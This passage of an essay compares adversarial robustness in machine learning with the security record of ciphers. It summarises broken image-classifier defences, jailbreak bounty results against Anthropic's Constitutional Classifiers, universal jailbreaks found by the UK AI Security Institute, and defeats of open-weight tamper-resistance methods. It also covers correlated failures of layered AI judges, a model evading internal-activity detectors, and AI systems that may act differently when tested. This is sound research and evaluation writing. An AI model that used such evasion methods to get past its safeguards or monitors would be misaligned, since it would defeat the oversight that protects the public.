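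Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted best. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD against a classifier throughout its training and taught it to label the altered pictures correctly. They hoped this would lead to a concrete security guarantee, at least against attackers who rely on gradients. They invited anyone to attack two of their classifiers.

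### Two classifiers under attack since 2017

In the *MNIST challenge* (2017), the classifier identifies handwritten digits, and an attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), the classifier sorts small colour photographs into ten categories, and the limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Without an attack, the two classifiers get 98.5% and 87.1% of the pictures right.

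The organisers at first kept the weights secret, so attackers had to practise on other networks. They released the digit classifier's weights in October 2017 and the photograph classifier's in December. The table gives the lowest accuracy anyone had achieved by each date. The last two figures for photographs come from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) and *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020).

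| Date | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017, weights secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| November to December 2017, weights public | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| May 2018 | 88.85% | – |
| August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| February 2019 | 88.42% | – |
| October 2019 | 88.32% | 44.03% |
| February to March 2020 | 88.06% | 43.99% |
| October 2020 | 88.04% | – |
| August 2021 | 88.00% | – |

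(The leaderboard dates the 88.06% entry to 29 February 2019, a day that didn't exist. The year was presumably 2020.)

Once the weights were public, the digit classifier's robust accuracy fell by 1.6 points in almost four years, or 162 of 10,000 pictures. The photograph classifier's fell by three points in a little over two years, mostly in the first nine months. Releasing the weights had caused much larger drops, of about three points for digits and 16 for photographs, using only standard attacks. A figure for robust accuracy therefore means little without a statement of what the attacker knew.

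The number of steps the attacks needed fell much faster than their success rate rose. Gowal and colleagues' attack on the photograph classifier took 180,000 steps per picture. Tashiro and colleagues did very slightly better with 3,200, a reduction by a factor of 56, or almost six bits. A quick version of their attack took 440 steps and still beat a carefully tuned PGD attack that took 180,000. Seven-round AES-128 has a similar history, in which later attacks need fewer resources but don't break more rounds.

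The digit challenge closed to new entries in May 2022. By then, new records were improving on the old ones by only a few hundredths of a point, so the curve may have flattened partly because people lost interest.

### Defences that failed at once

Most defences of the period did much worse. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. Using attacks designed for such defences, the researchers defeated six completely and one partly. Tested on their own, four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy, and the others at 5%, 9% and 55%. The paper appeared in February 2018, before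 the conference met.

A defence with obfuscated gradients stops the attacker from calculating how to change the input, but the damaging changes still exist. Some of the defences obfuscated their gradients on purpose, others by accident.

The other two defences used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the 2017 photograph classifier below its published 47%. The other defence was only 15% accurate under attack, even though the attack's changes to each image were limited to half the size. So adversarial training doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack, but in these two cases the accuracy it provided was real.

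Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. Allowing larger changes to a picture should make an attack more successful, for example, and allowing unlimited changes should make it succeed every time, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture. If random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses, something is wrong with the gradient attack. All of these checks had been run on the 2017 classifiers before publication.

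In 2017 almost no inventors of new defences had tested them with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defence. A third had done so in 2018, and nearly all had in 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless weakened all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In most cases, accuracy fell to that of a comparable undefended classifier. The researchers reported every defence they picked, but they picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field.

 

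Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques already in the literature, and they conclude that the original tests failed because of poor method. The inventors had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. The inventors of all but one defence acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

### A standard test

A month later, a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack made such mistakes much easier to catch. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning and counted a defence as failing on a picture if any of the four succeeded. The variety matters, since against one defence the first attack left accuracy at 89.48% and the second reduced it to zero.

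Retesting 49 classifiers with AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the original researchers had used an attack that needed far more computation, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure.

| Defence (photographs) | Published robust accuracy | With AutoAttack | Loss in points |
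|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 classifier | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3.0 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.3 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.3 |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.0 |

Of the 25 photograph classifiers tested at the usual limit of 8 steps, 16 lost less than six points and nine lost more than eleven. Published accuracy poorly predicted which group a defence fell into. Sixteen of the 25 had reported higher accuracy than the 2017 classifier, but seven of those turned out to be worse.

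Most of the defences whose measured robustness fell slowly had first been tested with a strong attack, so later attacks could lower the figure only slightly. The defences that collapsed had first been tested with an attack that didn't work on them. They had never been robust, and the retest corrected a measurement error. A defence's name doesn't show which group it belongs to, because several of the defences that collapsed were also called adversarial training.

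Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Results for a defence called k-winners-take-all support both claims. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and more runs of two of its component attacks cut it to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of a different version of the defence to 0.16%.

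### Where image classifiers stand in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for them, starting with the AutoAttack result. In April 2026 its table for photographs listed 98 defended classifiers. The 2017 classifier was 79th, with an accuracy of 44.04%, and the leader had 73.71%.

| Publication | Best robust accuracy on the 2026 table |
|---|---|
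| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

New defences therefore gained almost 30 points while the old classifier lost three. Someone who looked only at the top of the leaderboard would miss the old classifier's shrinking margin. The gains have also slowed, and the newest entries date from 2024, so either progress has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting.

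Even now, adaptive attacks have lowered the scores of a few entries near the top of the table. One would rank first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a tailored attack reduced that to 73.10%, which puts it second. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The scores of most ordinary adversarially trained classifiers have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A perfect score is not a realistic target, because some of the permitted changes make a picture hard even for people to recognise. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading entry, describes a small test in which people looked at the attacked pictures that the classifier had got wrong. They did about 25% worse on these than on the originals. If people would get all the other pictures right, their overall score would be about 90%, about 17 points above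 the best classifier's.

Defending a classifier also makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the same 98 classifiers with undefended ones. On unaltered photographs, the defended classifiers were on average 12 points less accurate than the best undefended one and about 7.6 points less accurate than undefended ones of similar design. The ten most robust still trailed the best undefended classifier by almost six points. Adding rounds to a cipher, by contrast, makes it slower but doesn't make it decrypt messages incorrectly.

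### Filters on language models

Language models have no comparable record, because developers keep replacing their safeguards. The best-documented case is Anthropic's series of filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. They screen users' messages and the model's replies, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

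The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to look for one in a prototype, with bounties of up to $15,000. A tester had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimates from usage logs that testers spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No one got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and no one got more than six in full detail.

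A failed search like this does give a rough lower limit on the average time needed to find a jailbreak. If jailbreaks turned up at a steady average rate of one every *m* hours, the chance of finding none in *T* hours would be e^(−*T*/*m*), which drops to 5% when *T* is about three times *m*. A fruitless search of 4,720 hours therefore suggests an average of at least 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak, or 1,100 using the lowest estimate of the hours spent. The calculation assumes that every tester's hour is equally useful, which is generous because an expert's hour may be as useful as a hundred amateur hours.

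It also applies only to the prototype, which refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical filter that increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the 4,720 hours of human testing provide no direct evidence about this filter.

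One apparent success against the prototype came from a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. As with AES, an implementation error can defeat the safeguard even if its design is sound.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further testing had found ways past the previous generation. The paper compared that generation with several successors on eight questions. It defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets more than five of them answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

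| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | four at half detail, found in 27 hours on average |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | one at half detail, found in 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | none at full detail in the bounty programme |

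The second system looks twice as strong as the first, but on small numbers. If the two were equally strong, a difference at least this large would still arise about a quarter of the time. The 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak, and testers reported their own hours. Anthropic also changed the bounties and the questions for the two-stage version. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

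The final system adds a detector that takes little compute and monitors the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack in over 1,700 hours of testing got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. They found the system the most robust of those they compared, and it flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic built the systems in both papers and ran both sets of tests, so these are the developers' own first measurements, like the published accuracies that AutoAttack later checked.

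The 27 hours for the previous generation can't be compared directly with the 1,600 for the prototype, because the first figure counts only the time of testers who succeeded, while the second includes the time of everyone who failed. The systems also differed, since the later one had to refuse far fewer harmless requests. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that the margin collapsed within a year. The further testing does show that a safeguard of this type can look stronger at first than it is, but not how much strength any one version lost.

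### Stronger safeguards, same result

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several developers, and in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later, a factor of about 40, or a little over five bits.

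This gain comes from new safeguards, like the rise from 44% to 74% on RobustBench. It doesn't show whether the older model, which took ten minutes to beat, can now be beaten faster. To measure that, the institute would have to keep the old model and its filters unchanged and have new testers attack them with newer methods. Developers have good reason to change a filter once somebody has beaten it, so the safeguards people care about most are the least likely to produce a long record.

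### Models that anyone can retrain

Openly released models are easier to study in this respect because their developers can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Researchers have tried to make the weights of such models resist further training.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published a safeguard called TAR, which they said would hold through hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that modest changes to the training set-up defeated both. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the image defences of 2018 and 2020, was on this team. As with those defences, the safeguards held against the attacks their inventors had tried but failed against slightly different ones.

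*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, reports that such methods withstand no more than a few dozen steps of further training. Its approach is to remove text about dangerous biology before training begins, so that the model never learns it. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods withstood.

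There is reason to expect this figure to last longer. Methods like TAR try to block access to an ability the model still has, so an attacker may find a shortcut to it. If the model never had the ability, the attacker has to teach it from scratch, which is the baseline equivalent to exhaustive search. But that baseline is low. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, 300 million tokens on a model of this size take about 10^19 operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can perform in less than a day. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, which resistance to retraining does not prevent.

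## Where does the comparison with ciphers hold, and where does it fail?

Nicholas Carlini helped break many of the image defences of 2018 and 2020, and he co-wrote the July 2026 paper on seven-round AES. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he suggested that AI defences might improve in the way ciphers did. He said that nobody can prove AES is secure in general, but that after twenty years of attacking ciphers and fixing the weaknesses they found, cryptographers had one that withstood attack.

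He was sceptical, though, because an AI model has to be useful first and secure second, while a cipher only has to be secure and its parts are much easier to analyse. He also warned that any two fields probably have more differences than similarities.

Three years earlier, he was more pessimistic. In his slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) said that getting to AES took less than six years, and complained that after more than six years machine-learning researchers still published defences "broken by undergrads". Counting from the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013, AI defences are long overdue if a good design takes six years, but have until about 2033 if it takes twenty. The longer timescale fits the history of ciphers better, since Rijndael was submitted 21 years after DES was adopted.

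### Does another layer multiply the attacker's work?

Carlini also compared the rounds of a cipher with layers of AI safeguards. An attacker can get through a few rounds of a block cipher but not the rest, and he thought developers might have to settle for something similar, such as twenty imperfect detectors. He worried that one new kind of attack might bypass them all.

The usual argument for several layers of protection is that their failure rates multiply, which is true only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten such layers, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise suggests several independent layers. But systems that different people build separately often fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment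 in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for systems that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the action's text. The other layers were AI models acting as judges.

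| Layers | Dangerous actions missed | Expected if failures were independent | Bits added by the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 10.5% | – | – |
| Two AI judges | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| One AI judge and the fixed rules | 1.3% | 1.4% | 3.1 |

The last column converts Yang's results into bits by counting each halving of the miss rate as one bit. Yang doesn't make this conversion. On that scale, a second AI judge adds one bit and the fixed rules add three. The fixed rules therefore come close to a late round of DES, which adds about four bits, though a round of AES can add 50. The comparison is loose, because nobody was trying to get past the layers in Yang's test.

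Yang instead calculates how many independent layers would perform as well as the actual layers combined. If referring an action to a human counts as a miss, any two AI judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four are equivalent to 1.65. The rules and one judge are equivalent to about two. All five layers together are equivalent to 2.8, though that figure depends on just two actions that every layer missed.

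A different mechanism doesn't help much if it is bad at the task. The rules missed 53% of actions from cloud computing and other areas that they did not cover. Yang also points out that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that adapts. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. An AI classifier cut this to 3% and another safeguard cut it to 65%, while the other five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, so even the strongest safeguard's measured protection depended on the attack used.

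The two researchers also checked whether safeguards failed on the same requests. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so even two runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was measurably more correlated than that. By one of their estimates, request difficulty explains 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the classifier. Shared failures may therefore result more from the requests than from any similarity between the safeguards, but this doesn't help a developer much, because the easy requests get through either way.

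Testing the layers separately also made the whole system look better than it was. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the combined layers let through more attacks than expected from the separate results. They also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

None of these studies explains why rounds add so much more than filters, but a likely reason is that each round scrambles the output of the one before, and the attacker never sees the results in between. Two filters usually check the same request, so whatever makes it look harmless to one may also fool the other. This would also explain why AES can use ten nearly identical rounds, whereas ten identical filters would be no better than one.

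Attack success rates may still understate what layered defences achieve. Carlini's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which researchers got a model to write database code without alerting detectors that monitored its internal activity. Evading one detector barely affected the code. The model could also evade detectors at every layer of the network, but its code was then so bad that it probably wouldn't have worked.

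Filters face a theoretical limit as well. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a mathematical result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards always leaves gaps. AES has a gap too, since exhaustive search always works eventually, but that search takes too much computation to be practical. The result on filters doesn't show that finding their gaps takes a lot of computation, and a related experiment got past the filters on several commercial chatbots.

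### A target that keeps changing

AES has stayed the same since 2001, so each attack can build on the last, whereas a company that hosts an AI model can change it overnight. This speed is a big advantage over cryptography, where retiring SHA-1 will have taken 25 years. Quanta Magazine notes that developers can often respond to a new jailbreak by adding a filter, without retraining the model. But a quick fix may block only the attack that prompted it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares such fixes to "bandaids" and warns that many similar attacks may still work.

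Frequent changes also make it hard to tell whether a margin is shrinking. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that research on attacking and defending language models is not making progress, because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones with image classifiers. They complain that companies update hosted models without announcing it, so researchers don't know which version they have tested.

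Yang encountered this problem by accident. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider of one of the AI judges supplied a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the record of each call, which Yang's earlier data had not included.

Released weights are a better match for a cipher. They also resemble recorded encrypted messages, because strangers hold copies and the owner can no longer improve the protection on those copies. No source seems to draw this second parallel.

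### Deciding what counts as broken

AES-128 is designed to provide 128 bits of security, and a practical attack either recovers the key or fails. Harm from an AI model is not defined this precisely. Rando and colleagues say researchers now usually use another AI model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and that these judges are less reliable than people and can themselves be attacked.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how unreliable such verdicts can be. When they gave their automated grader the same prompt twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. They also had a person check 618 answers, mostly ones on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or refused to judge. The person counted 494 of them as successful attacks, and the automated graders counted 402.

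Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could easily hide slow erosion like that of the 2017 image classifier, which lost three percentage points in two years. How results are counted can matter just as much. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral to a human counted as a catch or a miss.

Carlini thinks evaluation is the larger obstacle. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said he could find out in two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, and that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. He conceded that text might be easier to defend than images, because it offers an attacker fewer possible inputs.

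Cryptographers also disagree about how to count the work an attack takes, for example over biclique attacks and over whether to include the victim's encryptions. These disputes matter less because the attacks are impossible to carry out however the work is counted. Some AI failures are as clear as a recovered key. Rando and colleagues accept that when an attacker tries to make an AI agent send an unauthorised email, a test can measure success directly. The comparison with ciphers therefore works better for agents' actions than for chatbots' text.

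### How much warning do defenders get?

Cryptographers usually get early warning that an algorithm is weakening. SHA-1's users had twelve years between the first theoretical attack on the full function and the first collision. But Carlini exaggerated when he said that, because attacks only get better, cryptographers would be frightened by even an attack on AES-128 that took 2^127 steps, half the work of trying every key. Biclique attacks needed fewer steps than that in 2011, and nobody replaced AES.

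Such warnings are possible because people can describe attacks they can't carry out. An attack that needs 2^90 operations can appear in a journal decades before anyone can run it. Safeguards on language models leave almost no room for an academic break of this kind, though nobody seems to have made this point in print. Experts need only minutes or hours to get past them, so whoever finds a method can use it the same day, and the first sign of weakness is usually a working bypass. Goldwasser's result comes closest to an exception, but the experiment on commercial chatbots followed it within months.

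Capability evaluations can give earlier warning, because a model may manage part of a dangerous task before it can do the whole task, and because evaluators can pay for more computing than most attackers would. As computing gets cheaper, an ability that is expensive to bring out today may be cheap to bring out in a few years. A theoretical attack on a cipher can likewise become practical as hardware improves, though that is likely to take much longer.

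Cryptographic schemes can also break without warning, as MISTY1 suddenly did. SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, reached the fourth stage of the selection process before researchers broke it completely. According to Anthropic, the attack took an hour on a laptop.

### AI attackers in both fields

AI models now help attack both ciphers and AI safeguards, so designers in both fields want to use them before attackers do. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because so many new standards are still under review. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) reports thirteen practical results against hash functions, some of them built from AES, and releases the AI-based tools behind them. It argues that designers and public evaluators need the same analytical power as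 attackers before anyone deploys a system.

AI developers can attack their own safeguards before releasing a model, but they release new models every few months, whereas a NIST competition takes years. They also have more trouble than cryptographers telling whether an attack has worked, because few safeguards have a test as simple as recovering a random key.

An AI model that judges whether a safeguard held may miss the same flaws as the model that built the safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If so, layers of AI judges could become less independent over time, even as each judge improves.

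Some safety claims concern the AI system's own behaviour, with no outside attacker. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a passage quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, says that designing a smarter-than-human AI involves a strain similar to the one an intelligent adversary puts on cryptography. The parallel is weaker for testing, because a cipher works the same way whether or not anyone is examining it, and developers can't assume this of a capable AI model.

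### Which practices could AI developers borrow?

Cryptographers begin with a precise claim. In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) urged machine-learning researchers to do the same and to design defences around the attacker's goals and abilities rather than particular attacks. His comparison of the fields lists proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security and "making progress?" in machine learning.

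*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) is a direct attempt to borrow the method. It states an assumption about how hard it is to fool a simple classifier, and proves that a larger system is at least as hard to attack. The assumption is unproven, but other researchers can test it.

A comparable claim for a language model would be that an attack takes at least a certain number of hours under fixed conditions. Anthropic fixed most of the conditions in its bounty programmes but didn't claim a minimum time. Even if such a claim held, the safeguard could fail in practice, because a real attacker can ask questions that aren't on the list used in the test. The claim for AES has similar limits, because it doesn't cover careless implementations.

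Deliberately weakened versions of AI safeguards already exist. So few attacks succeeded against Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest classifier that the researchers had little to compare, so they removed it and attacked the other six safeguards as a group. Researchers can also restrict the attacker. Rando and colleagues mention limiting how far an attacker may alter a sentence, but say researchers have largely avoided such "toy" problems.

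They also give the opposing view, that the field has moved on to the threats that matter. They answer that researchers who can't solve a small, well-defined problem have little hope of solving a large, vague one. Fluri and colleagues caution that, even in cryptography, an attack on a weakened scheme may use techniques that don't work on the full one.

Public tables of the best attacks are harder to transfer from ciphers to AI. RobustBench provides one for image classifiers, but no equivalent seems to exist for hosted chatbots. An attack on seven rounds of AES endangers nobody, whereas a published jailbreak may work for every reader until the developer blocks it. A table for chatbots could give the date, system version and effort needed for each attack without describing the method. The UK's AI Security Institute already reports some results this way.

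Withholding the method makes it harder for others to improve an attack. Every improvement in the attacks on seven-round AES depended on the full details of earlier ones. Outsiders also can't check a result that consists only of a number of hours. Rando and colleagues warn that keeping researchers from studying a system thoroughly has led to serious security breaches in the past.

Cryptographers face the same conflict when an attack threatens a system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026 and published it in July. Disclosure was fairly easy because nobody had deployed HAWK. It left open what researchers should do about a weakness in a system that people already use. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that question in December and withheld their methods.

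Open competitions have a good record in cryptography. CryptanalysisBench includes 47 former NIST competition candidates with known practical attacks, and of these only SIKE got past the second stage. The *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) applied the idea to image classifiers. Contestants submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, so contestants did not choose which attacks their defences faced.

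A similar competition for commercial safeguards would require companies to publish designs that they now keep private. Cryptographers have accepted publication since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that trust in a cipher must not depend on keeping its design secret. Secrecy may give a filter some protection, but a company that relies on it can't know how much protection would remain if the design leaked. AI also has no counterpart to NIST that could choose a winner for everyone to use.

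Margins need dates as well, because they describe only the best attack known at the time. The image leaderboards record when new results appeared, but no developer of a hosted language model seems to publish a dated margin for its safeguards. A safety case would be a natural place for one. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already have to produce safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. It also warns that a safety case may leave out important risks.

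A safety case can also go out of date. If it depends on a safeguard that takes seven hours to beat, it fails when somebody beats that safeguard in one hour. Anthropic's regular risk reports update the company's arguments, mostly in words rather than figures. A developer could go a step beyond what the *International AI Safety Report* proposes and state in advance which attack result would invalidate its safety case. Outsiders would then know what to look for, as they do with a cipher's key length. But a developer might choose a result that nobody is likely to achieve or report.

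Retirement rules agreed in advance are the rarest of these practices in AI. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close by committing the company to stop offering a model to new customers if the model later passed tests it had failed. No developer appears to have set a date or an attack cost at which it must replace a safeguard. A company can also change a rule it set for itself. NIST's experience with SHA-1 suggests that users ignore even an independent body's advice for years unless a deadline or a purchasing rule backs it up. For released weights, a retirement rule could only stop the developer from distributing new copies.
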